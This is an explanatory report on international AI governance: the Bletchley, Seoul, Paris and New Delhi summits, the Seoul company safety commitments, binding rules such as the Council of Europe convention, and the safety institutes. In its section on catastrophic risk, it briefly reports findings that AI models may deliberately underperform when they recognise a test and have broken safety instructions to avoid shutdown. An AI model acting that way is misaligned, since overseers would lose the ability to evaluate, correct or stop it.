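# Models of international AI governance: summit diplomacy, rights-based regulation and development-centred approaches

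## The three approaches and the questions to ask of them

International governance of artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the agreements, laws and organisations through which governments try to influence how companies build AI and how people use it, both at home and abroad. No single treaty or body covers the whole field. Governments have taken three main approaches. They meet at summits and issue voluntary declarations, they write binding laws to protect people's rights, or they agree on texts and found bodies meant to spread AI's benefits to poorer countries.

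### Why governments want international rules

Most governments are dealing with AI developed in other countries. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) counts 59 notable AI models produced by institutions in the United States in 2025, 35 in China and 13 in the rest of the world. The report is the work of 40 experts on a panel that the General Assembly created in 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which used a February 2026 copy of a database that keeps growing, counts 50 for the United States, 30 for China and 5 for third-placed South Korea. In both counts, the United States and China account for more than four-fifths of the models. Computing power is similarly concentrated. The United States holds 75% of the capacity of the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, and China holds 15%. Private companies built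 about nine in ten of the notable models, and three of them, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, account for 42 of the 95 in Stanford's count.

Private firms therefore make many of the decisions about safeguards and about when a model is ready for release. The United Nations panel found that government experts mostly see the test results that developers choose to share, and that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the strongest models. A country that runs its services on foreign models gains access to AI but loses practical control over the models' safeguards. Two terms from this debate recur in the cases. The AI divide is the gap between countries in the ability to build, use and shape AI. AI sovereignty is a country's ability to run and control the AI it depends on.

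Several governments have regulated AI at home. But a small country that sets demanding rules alone has little bargaining power, and its rules cannot prevent some harms. Some developers, for example, publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, so that anyone can download and alter them. Once that happens, the panel judged, the developer has almost no way to prevent misuse, and neither does its home government.

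Governments can agree that some international rules would help and still disagree about what the rules are for. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that at United Nations talks in the summer of 2026, the American official spoke about adoption and economic growth, while the European Union's (EU's) representative warned of a race to the bottom, in which countries compete by loosening safeguards. Many governments of the Global South, the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania taken as a political group, have a more basic problem, which is that they take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. The panel cites a United Nations trade and development estimate that puts the number of absent countries at 118, most of them in the Global South.

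The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), guided by more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" about when to act. Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. This dilemma affects the choice of legal instrument, because some instruments take months to produce and are easy to revise, while others take years and are hard to change.

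### Declarations, laws and treaties

Here, "declaration" means a text that governments endorse politically but that creates no legal duty. Some texts with that title are binding, because legal force depends on whether the parties intended to create obligations. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that states often choose the word deliberately to avoid binding themselves, and gives the 1992 Rio Declaration as an example. The 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong, however, was a treaty. A non-binding text can also gain legal force over time, as parts of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights did when they became customary law (rules that states follow in practice because they consider them legally required). No AI declaration is old enough for this to have happened.

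Domestic or EU law binds the people and companies within its reach once it applies, without the consent of any foreign government. It affects other countries through the market. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires providers that place high-risk systems on the EU market to report serious incidents, so a company on another continent must comply if it wants European customers for such a system. Other governments may then copy the law. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this spread of European rules the "Brussels effect". Csernatoni (2024), in *The AI Governance Arms Race*, doubted that the AI Act would set the world's norms in this way, because China was also regulating AI and setting standards with influence abroad. Where the effect does occur, it extends rules to countries that had no vote on them.

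The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever it is called. States usually make treaties in steps, which news reports tend not to distinguish clearly.

Signing most large treaties signals that a state means to continue and entitles it to ratify, but does not bind it to the treaty's duties. The state takes on one narrow obligation, which is not to act in ways that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless it makes clear that it will not join. Some agreements, mostly routine ones between two states, do bind on signature. Otherwise, a state formally agrees to be bound when it ratifies. Between signing and ratifying, a government has time to win approval at home and pass the laws it needs. A state that did not sign can often accede later, with the same legal effect as ratification.

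A ratified treaty takes effect only when it enters into force, which happens once it has met its own conditions, typically a minimum number of ratifications. The parties must then perform it in good faith and cannot use their domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a third state without that state's consent, so a treaty on advanced AI that neither the United States nor China ratified would place no duty on either.

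The Council of Europe's convention on AI shows the steps a treaty goes through, and why the number of signatories is a poor guide to how many governments it binds. The Council, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the convention to states and to the EU itself. The EU signed on 5 September 2024. The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the EU ratified on 15 May 2026, twenty months after signing (Council of Europe, 2026). This did not bring the convention into force. That requires five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The convention then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month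 wait, so a fifth ratification on 10 January would bring it into force on 1 May. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but that month the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* still gave no entry-into-force date for the EU.

### The three approaches

In summit diplomacy, leaders and ministers meet at the invitation of a host government, usually with company executives present, and close with a declaration or a set of voluntary pledges. The standard example is the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, where governments acknowledged that AI could pose high risks but took on no legal duty to address them. The method is quick, and rivals can sign the same text because nobody has to change a law. Csernatoni called the result "pageantry", high-profile gatherings that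 often produce only symbolic texts, but granted that summits are well placed to start other negotiations.

Rights-based regulation means binding rules whose stated purpose includes protecting people's legal rights against harm from AI. The Council of Europe's convention is the clearest case. Its aim, stated in its first article, is that activities throughout the life of an AI system be consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Later chapters cover legal remedies and the management of risks and impacts. Under this approach, the duties of a state or company are based on what it owes a person whom an AI system might wrong, for example by discriminating.

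A development-centred approach prioritises access to AI, skills, computing power and economic growth in poorer countries. One example is the African Union's 2024 Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy, which presents AI as a tool for the continent's social and economic development. In *Pragmatic pluralism*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025) studied 327 documents from the African Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the Asia-Pacific trade forum APEC and the G20 group of large economies. They argue that capacity-building in such forums serves the purpose that penalties serve elsewhere, because members comply when their peers help them to. Capacity-building here means helping countries gain the skills, data, computing power and institutions to use and govern AI. The argument is persuasive where a government is willing to comply but lacks the means, though it has less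 to offer when a company or state does not want to comply.

These are ideal types, simplified models for comparison that no real case fully matches. One case can fall under two headings because the labels describe different things. "Summit" describes a way of meeting, "development-centred" describes a purpose, and "rights-based regulation" describes both a purpose and a legal form. The New Delhi summit of 2026 was a summit with a development agenda. The EU AI Act protects rights and also contains rules on systemic risk, its term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025, combines development aims with a standing body.

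The division into three approaches obscures some features of the field that other divisions show. Digital Watch's *Global AI governance and emerging regulatory approaches* compares the field by jurisdiction, covering the EU, the United States, China and the United Nations. It includes China's binding rules of 2022 and 2023 on recommendation algorithms and generative AI services, which combine user protections with control over content and do not fit neatly into any of the three approaches.

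Turobov and colleagues raise a deeper objection, that the legal form of rules matters less than what the rules do. The EU relies on legal compliance to reduce bias in AI systems, while ASEAN relies on voluntary standards and notices to users, and the researchers regard the two approaches as functionally equivalent. They base this on official documents, which they sorted by theme with the help of a language model and checked by hand. The documents show that the forums set themselves similar goals, but they cannot show whether a voluntary standard reduces bias as much as a law does. Legal form probably matters more for the gravest risks, because the most worrying developers are those who would ignore a voluntary standard.

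### Three questions for every case

**What does the instrument aim at?** The title, preamble or first article usually states the purpose, but the duties that come later are better evidence of the aim. If governments promise to narrow the AI divide but commit no money, computing power or training, the text states a development purpose without imposing a duty to pursue it. An answer to this question therefore has to give both the aim and who must do what to serve it.

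**Who belongs to it?** This covers who may join, who has joined, and who was present during the drafting, including companies and civil society (organisations that are neither government nor business, such as rights groups, unions and charities). These can be very different groups. Canada, Israel and Japan have signed the Council of Europe's convention, although none of them is a European state. The AI Act reaches companies around the world, but only the EU's own institutions and member states could vote on it. For rules on the most powerful systems, participation by the two countries where companies train most of them may matter more than participation by a hundred others.

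**What does it do about catastrophic risk?** Catastrophic risk here means the risk of harm on the scale of mass casualties, or of lasting loss of human control over AI systems. The concern centres on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based international organisation, defines frontier AI somewhat more widely. Its definition includes specialised models and AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human intervention, and sets no threshold for size or computing power. Without a fixed threshold the definition does not go out of date, but applying it requires measuring capability. That is getting harder because, as the United Nations panel warned, AI models may recognise a test and lower their performance on it.

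The meaning of "catastrophic" varies between sources. The World Internet Conference groups catastrophic with existential risks, meaning widespread harms that are difficult to reverse and could threaten humanity's long-term survival. The panel writes of "catastrophic outcomes" and gives examples of misuse ranging from biotechnology to fraud. The two differ less on the evidence. The panel reports that AI systems in laboratory tests have broken their safety instructions to avoid a shutdown, and that developers have no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. The World Internet Conference accepts that the consequences could be far-reaching but finds the conditions that would trigger them poorly understood, and it ranks crime, false information and failures of critical systems as the most pressing concerns today. Governments that leave catastrophic risk out of a text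 may likewise have judged other concerns more pressing, rather than overlooked the danger.

The third question has three parts: whether the text names the risk, whether it assigns a duty, and whether anyone enforces that duty. General language does not count as naming the risk. The United Nations' Global Digital Compact of 2024 refers to "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, a phrase that could cover concerns about a faulty tax chatbot as well as a system that helps someone make a biological weapon. A text assigns a duty if it requires a particular actor to do a particular thing, such as test a model for dangerous capabilities before release. Sixteen companies pledged at the Seoul summit in 2024 to publish their safety protocols, but the pledge is voluntary, so it does not assign a duty.

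Enforcement requires someone independent of the developer who can find out about a breach and impose a consequence. This is the hardest part to put in place, even for governments that want it. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. In most of the others, a regulator with a clear legal duty to enforce the rules might never learn that a company had broken them.

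## The summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris

Britain, South Korea and France hosted the first three AI summits between November 2023 and February 2025. The governments' joint declaration at Bletchley Park warned that AI could cause catastrophic harm, but the joint statement from Paris did not mention this risk. Companies made the most specific promises about it.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

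The first summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the country house where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. The British government capped attendance at 100 people from 30 countries, as the Washington think tank CSIS noted in *France’s AI Action Summit*. The governments attending endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published.

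Much of the declaration concerns AI in general. Its signatories observed that people already encounter AI in housing, employment, health and justice, and they listed human rights, fairness, bias and privacy among the issues to address. They also welcomed policies that help developing countries build AI capacity. But the summit is remembered for a paragraph on frontier AI, in which the governments attributed the danger to deliberate misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which means systems that pursue something other than what people wanted. They were most concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and the chance that AI would make disinformation worse. They agreed that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

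The Bletchley Declaration explicitly names catastrophic risk but assigns nobody a duty to reduce it. The signatories did agree that developers of unusually powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and they encouraged companies to be open about how they plan to measure and limit dangerous capabilities. The governments themselves planned to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to make policy at home, where they expected their approaches to differ.

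Twenty-eight countries and the EU endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, and New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024. China's endorsement was probably the most important, because an agreement among Western governments alone would have missed the second-largest group of developers. It also meant that the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, had both accepted in writing that people might lose control of AI systems. The declaration is the only one of the three summit texts that both countries endorsed. The United States signed the Seoul Declaration of 2024 without China, and China signed the Paris statement of 2025 without the United States.

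Two projects from Bletchley continued after the summit. The British government announced a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, led by the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and told the UK Parliament that it had launched the world's first AI safety institute. The report became a series, now called the International AI Safety Report. A draft of the first edition was released at the Seoul summit, the final version shortly before the Paris summit, and the latest edition in February 2026. The report serves the first of the two tasks governments set themselves at Bletchley by giving countries with different policies a common account of the evidence.

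An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and researches their risks. It gives a state some expertise of its own, but it needs access to the models, which Britain had requested but not required. Four major developers agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before release. Nearly six months later, three of the four had yet to provide that access, according to a Politico report that Computer Weekly cited in *16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. When Computer Weekly asked the responsible British ministry whether voluntary commitments were enough, it pointed to the new commitments companies had just made in Seoul.

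### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, with Britain as co-chair. Leaders agreed on a declaration with an annex, and ministers issued a statement on the second day. The declaration had far fewer signatories than Bletchley's. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, China did not sign but left open the possibility of taking part in future.

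The agenda had already begun to widen in Seoul, where the signatories' declaration put innovation and inclusivity beside safety as goals and called for national governance frameworks that can work together. It also called for more safety institutes to join an international network, and its annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), published by the UK government, backed closer scientific cooperation. Ministers went further on the second day, aiming to develop proposals on severe risks with companies, civil society and academics in time for the next summit. In *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the UK government presented this as a first step towards global standards. The statement governments signed in Paris nine months later contains no such proposals.

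Sixteen companies made more specific promises than the governments by agreeing to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Three of them came from countries that had not signed the declaration: Zhipu from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the time of the Paris summit. Such a framework is a written policy on how the company will test its models for dangerous capabilities and what it will do about the results.

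*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), held in full by the policy archive AGORA, has eight numbered paragraphs, and the first four describe a procedure.

A company begins by assessing a model's risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessment should cover what the model can do, where people will use it and how well the safeguards work. It should also consider tests by outside evaluators and governments, again as appropriate.

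The company then sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless something reduced it. It should explain how it chose them, and it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed one. One threshold in Anthropic's policy, quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by the research group METR, is the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical background to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Testers compare what such people could achieve with full access to the model against what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023, assuming that they have funding and up to a year. Thresholds of this kind measure capability, so a model can cross one before anyone has been harmed.

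In the third paragraph, companies promise to say which safeguards will keep the risk below the threshold. Examples include changing how the model behaves and guarding its unreleased weights against theft. Guarding the weights matters because a thief with a copy could undo the changes to the model's behaviour.

Under the fourth paragraph, a company may continue developing or deploying a model only if it judges that the risk remaining after safeguards would stay below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve that, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The UK government featured this promise prominently in its announcement of the deal. OpenAI's framework at the time expressed this as a scoring rule. Testers rated a model's risk, after accounting for safeguards, as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI could release a model rated medium or below, could continue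 developing but not release one rated high, and could do neither with one rated critical.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls these rules "if-then commitments", because a company decides in advance how it will respond if a model reaches a given capability. Deciding early helps because managers choose the rule before they have a finished product and a launch date, when they would lose little by stopping. They may not keep to the rule once they have more to lose.

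In the remaining paragraphs, companies promise to keep improving their methods, assign people and resources to the work, and tell the public how they are carrying out the commitments. They may withhold details if disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit, but they should still share these details with trusted bodies, such as their home government, as appropriate. They must also explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved in checking their work.

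This is more detailed than most summit texts, and it deals directly with catastrophic risk. But each company chooses its own thresholds, runs its own tests and judges its own safeguards, and no outside body can overrule it. The introduction also allows a company's approach to "evolve in the future", provided that the company publishes the change and its reasons. Some flexibility is sensible in a young science, since a threshold written in 2024 may turn out to measure the wrong thing. It also lets a company weaken its framework and argue that it has followed the agreed procedure.

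### What became of the companies' promises

The deadline was 10 February 2025, the opening day of the Paris summit. Three days earlier, the UK government added more signatories to its page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia brought the total to twenty.

The number of companies that met the commitment depends on how compliance is judged. CSIS reported that many signatories had complied by the time of the summit. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a stricter test and found that ten of the original sixteen had not publicly met every part of the commitment by the deadline. Those ten included Meta and xAI, although both published something. The group gave six companies an F, and Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-minus. It judged that even the better frameworks had vague thresholds that left out some risks.

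METR counted published policies without grading them. In March 2025, its list *Frontier AI Safety Policies* showed that twelve of the twenty signatories had published a policy, although xAI's was still a draft. Ten of the twelve were among the original sixteen signatories. Six companies had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. In November, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) still counted eight signatories without a framework, including all three Chinese companies. Missing the deadline seems to have had few consequences for these companies, since the commitments provide for no penalty.

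A company's published framework did not necessarily include everything the company had promised in Seoul. METR checked the twelve policies for common elements, and the table lists METR's counts next to the paragraphs of the commitments that they roughly match.

| Element of the policy | Seoul paragraph | Policies that had it, March 2025 (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | II | 9 |
| Security for model weights | III | 11 |
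| Safeguards on deployment | III | 11 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | IV | 8 |
| Conditions for halting development | IV | 7 |
| Internal or external accountability | VI | 10 |

Signatories were least likely to fulfil the most demanding commitment, which was to set conditions under which they would stop developing a model. Only seven of the twenty had written down such conditions: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The policies also varied in the risks they covered. Most addressed biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, but Meta's left out loss of control, and Cohere's was mainly about risks to its business customers, such as malware and discriminatory outputs. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) later scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. The scores were low, and many commitments were too vague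 for an outsider to check.

Some of the vagueness was deliberate. In its framework, Meta promised to protect the weights of its most dangerous models as far as was "commercially practicable", which leaves the company to decide how much protection is practicable. Google wrote that its adoption of the protocols in its own framework might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones, because some safeguards do society much less good if only one developer applies them. For example, if one company withholds a dangerous capability and another releases it a month later, the public is protected for only that month. However, paragraph IV of the Seoul text does not make the signatories' promise to stop conditional on their competitors doing the same.

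By 2026, companies were openly withdrawing from that promise. Anthropic had published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and the Midas Project had ranked it highest. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, which had applied regardless of what rivals were doing. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dates from the same month, and METR's *Published company policies* lists four revisions since then. Dropping the commitments is hard to reconcile with paragraph IV, though Anthropic could point to the clause that lets a signatory's approach evolve.

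In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, published ratings of AI companies by a panel of reviewers. The reviewers concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as Anthropic, had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development near a danger threshold, which they called "moving the goalposts" (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). The institute has long argued for stricter limits on AI, and a more sympathetic reader might see some of these changes as corrections to rules that had proved unworkable. All four companies were among the seven that had a condition for halting development in March 2025, so if the reviewers are right, at most three of the twenty signatories still have one at its original strength.

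The Seoul commitments had an effect. Before May 2024 only a handful of companies had such policies, and within a year a dozen did, most of them with thresholds and tests that outsiders could read and criticise. The companies were willing to publish rules but much less willing to be held to the one that would require them to pause. Google's argument about competitors helps explain why. A pause hurts the company that pauses, while the benefit depends on what everyone else does, so each company has a reason to wait for the others. Companies cannot easily solve that problem by making individual promises, but a government can solve it within its own borders by applying the same rule to all of them.

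### Paris, February 2025

France hosted the third summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair, and named it the AI Action Summit, whereas Britain's had been the AI Safety Summit. CSIS took "action" to mean the adoption of AI, and the programme largely supports that interpretation. France Diplomatie's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists five themes, none of them specifically about frontier risk: public service AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Attendance grew from 100 guests at Bletchley to more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. This suited France, which wanted to attract investors, but made it harder to agree on anything demanding.

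The main announcements were about investment. France said it had secured more than €109 billion in commitments for AI over the following years. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced a further €200 billion for Europe. More than 60 companies and investors had pledged €150 billion of this, and the Commission would add the other €50 billion. President Emmanuel Macron promoted French nuclear power as a source of electricity for AI. When he described a European model for AI, he talked about protecting intellectual property, creativity and children. CSIS noted that he left out fundamental rights and safety, which had been at the centre of EU policy since 2020.

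The joint statement sets six priorities, among them wider access to AI, open and trustworthy systems, innovation without market concentration, and positive effects on work. It also launched or welcomed several projects. Nine countries founded a platform to support AI in the public interest, the International Energy Agency would host an observatory on AI's energy use, and a network of observatories would study AI's effects on jobs. The statement does not specify a funding amount for any of these projects.

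The statement did address safety, although CSIS came close to suggesting that it did not. The signatories wanted AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on AI safety and "noted" the companies' voluntary commitments. But the only risk they promised to keep addressing was the risk to information integrity. They did not mention catastrophic harm, loss of control or frontier models, or that the companies' deadline had fallen on the first day of the summit. According to CSIS, none of the companies presented its framework there, and they used the stage to talk about new products instead.

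Reports differ on how many signed the statement. The official list, which the Élysée, the French president's office, issued on 11 February 2025 with its *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive*, has 60 names: 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. The Prime Minister of Canada published the English text with the same 60. CSIS counted 61, and others gave 57 countries. The figure of 57 probably comes from an early version, which Digital Watch reproduced under *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). That version lists Estonia twice, omits Cambodia and adds 15 institutions, including the United Nations and the AI company Hugging Face.

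China and India signed, but the United States and Britain did not. Four other countries that had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration (Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey) are also missing from the official list of signatories, but their absence attracted little notice.

In his first address abroad, the American vice president, JD Vance, had told the other leaders that his government wanted the United States to keep its lead in AI, and warned that hasty legislation could kill the technology. He criticised two EU laws by name, saying that the Digital Services Act pushed American companies towards censorship and that the General Data Protection Regulation made selling in Europe so complicated that some small companies gave up. He offered to work with other countries, but not with authoritarian governments that use AI for surveillance and propaganda. He left before von der Leyen,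 who spoke next, could reply.

Vance also argued that the loudest calls for safety rules often come from large companies that would gain if regulation kept smaller competitors out. This is a real danger, because a big company can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than a small one. Three Oxford academics, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, replied in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance* that anyone who takes this concern seriously should ask whether a few companies ought to dominate AI at all, and they doubted that the Trump administration would use competition law to break that dominance. Vance's argument is also weaker against duties that apply only to the developers of the most capable models, since these fall mainly on the large companies themselves.

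The United States gave no immediate reason for refusing to sign the statement, Reuters reported. According to CSIS, American officials reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. A British government spokesperson, by contrast, told the *Financial Times* that the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security. The prime minister's spokesperson said Britain would sign only what was in its national interest.

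The United States apparently found the text too intrusive, while Britain found it too thin. Tasioulas and his colleagues doubted the British explanation. They thought the government wanted to stay close to Washington and already preferred lighter regulation than the EU's. Both accounts may be true. The statement is vague about governance and does not address national security, but Britain had already signed a text with no binding duties at its own summit, so vagueness alone does not explain why it refused to sign this one.

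### Two readings of the change

Tasioulas and colleagues welcomed the turn away from what they called "AI safety" rhetoric about existential threats. They thought the Paris statement reflected more widely shared concerns about sustainability, human rights, inclusion and the future of work. The argument for this view is that these problems already affect people, and that governments should give more attention to workers who lose their jobs than to a disaster that may never happen. The broader agenda also helps to explain why more than twice as many countries signed in Paris as at Bletchley. Every government has a labour market to consider, while those without frontier developers at home have little to do at a meeting about frontier models.

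Others, including many civil society groups that had been enthusiastic after Bletchley, thought the summits had lost their purpose. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the statement, which it considered vague and unambitious, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". They argued that frontier models had become far more capable since November 2023, so the risks that governments had identified at Bletchley had grown while attention to them shrank. Labour ministries, data protection authorities and courts already deal with many of the present harms, but few international meetings bring together the governments and companies that could address the extreme ones.

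The summit texts cannot settle the two sides' disagreement about how likely a catastrophe is, but they do show that the Bletchley signatories had not ignored present harms in favour of distant ones. The Bletchley declaration also covers bias, privacy, employment and the needs of developing countries. The Paris statement gave these subjects more room and added energy and labour markets, but it could have done so without dropping the paragraph on catastrophic harm. It also did little to protect people who suffer from present harms, because its signatories agreed to study AI's effects on work and energy but placed no new duties on employers or AI companies. Tasioulas and colleagues approved of the new themes but also judged Paris a missed opportunity, in their case because the democracies had failed to agree on a common approach to regulation.

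They suspected that American pressure was beginning to draw Europe towards lighter rules, whereas scholars had predicted that the "Brussels effect" would draw the United States towards European ones. The EU had just abandoned a planned directive on liability for harm caused by AI, which American businesses had criticised, and Macron was calling for simpler, more business-friendly regulation. Two examples from one month are weak evidence, and the EU had its own economic reasons for wanting simpler rules.

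Some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking governments to stop holding the summits and concentrate on work already under way elsewhere, including the planned United Nations scientific panel. The series continued, with India as the next host.

### The safety institutes since Paris

The institutes continued after the political mood changed, but several were renamed. Days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which matches the government's complaint that the Paris statement had neglected national security. In June 2025 the United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The international network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024, dropped "safety" from its title in December 2025 and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.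 Around the time of the Paris summit, China announced that it had set up its own counterpart, which CSIS described as working rather differently from the British and American bodies.

Replacing "safety" with "security" in an institute's name need not change its work. Testing whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon is the same job under either name. But the name does indicate what governments are now comfortable defending in public, and that can affect which tests get funded. "Security" describes protection against misuse by criminals and hostile states well, but it is a less natural term for addressing the other danger governments identified at Bletchley, that people might fail to control the systems they had built.

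Access to models remains the institutes' weak point. In 2026 the obstacle was the United States government, which had asked American AI companies to withhold new models from the British institute. *Britain's AI testers return as calls for oversight widen* (Linford, 2026) reports that the government dropped the request in October. Three years after Bletchley, Britain could therefore test the strongest American models before release only if both the companies and the United States government were willing.

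## The New Delhi summit and the plans for Geneva

India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. It was the first of the series in the Global South, and the Indian government used it to shift the agenda from the safety of frontier models to the use of AI in poorer countries. More governments endorsed the New Delhi declaration than any earlier summit text, among them the United States, Britain and China. The declaration contains no funding commitments, deadlines or references to catastrophic risk.

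### What India wanted

India wanted to talk less about who builds the most capable models and more about how clinics, schools and farms could use existing ones. In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) call this a "third way" between the competing visions of the major AI powers. They work at Carnegie India, a think tank that advised one of the summit's working groups, so they know the process well but are not independent of it.

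Officials organised the programme around three themes, or "sutras" (people, planet and progress), and seven working groups, or "chakras". The declaration has a short section, called a pillar, for each working group.

India also had commercial reasons to host. Singh and colleagues report that the country generates nearly 20% of the world's data but has only about 3% of its data-centre capacity. Its 2026–27 budget introduced a long tax holiday for cloud companies that use Indian infrastructure, and India hoped to persuade the executives who came to New Delhi to use that infrastructure. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* describes the event as more of a trade show than a policy conference.

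### The seven pillars

India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the final text, which has fewer than 1,000 words excluding the list of endorsers. The table follows the text's order.

| Pillar | What the endorsers agreed | Platform or document |
|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI Resources | All countries need affordable access to AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
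| Economic Growth and Social Good | Open-source and other accessible AI can help successful uses spread | Global AI Impact Commons |
| Secure and Trusted AI | Security, voluntary industry measures and policies that enable innovation are important | Trusted AI Commons, with a guidance note |
| Science | Better access to research infrastructure can promote the use of AI in science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions |
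| Access for Social Empowerment | Collaboration can help more people adopt AI | An unnamed platform for exchanging knowledge |
| Human Capital | People need AI skills, from pupils to public officials | Principles for reskilling and a workforce playbook |
| Resilience, Innovation, and Efficiency | Energy-efficient AI systems are important | Guiding principles and an infrastructure playbook |

None of the seven sections contains a sum of money or a date. The word "voluntary" appears ten times. The endorsers mostly "take note of" the platforms. Governments use this diplomatic phrase to acknowledge that something exists without approving it or promising to support it.

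The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI addresses the AI divide most directly. It is meant to widen access to basic resources such as computing power and datasets, and to support innovation that suits local needs. *The Big Picture* (2026), a review of the summit by the consultancy The Asia Group, describes the Charter as a commitment by nations to expand affordable access. The declaration does not support that description, because its endorsers only took note of the Charter and called it "voluntary and non-binding". Singh and colleagues report that 25 countries and international organisations endorsed the Charter, little more than a quarter of the number that endorsed the declaration.

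The Global AI Impact Commons is an online collection of AI projects that have already produced measurable benefits. Each entry lists the project's results, its partners and the money, staff and technology it required, in a standard format, so that officials in other countries can judge whether it would work there. One entry describes Adalat AI, a tool for courtrooms in India. African countries that share India's common-law tradition can adapt it fairly easily, and some are now piloting it. This is a modest but practical form of capacity-building. Singh and colleagues, whose institution contributed to the Commons, warn that the collection will go out of date without a permanent home and stable funding. They also want it to include failed projects, which might be as useful as the successes to a ministry choosing what to buy.

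The sections on science, social empowerment and human capital are vaguer. Research institutions may pool their capabilities through the science network, and governments may exchange lessons through the platform for social empowerment, but the endorsers did not promise to join either. They offered principles and a playbook for skills. Microsoft separately promised to train 20 million Indian workers in AI by 2028.

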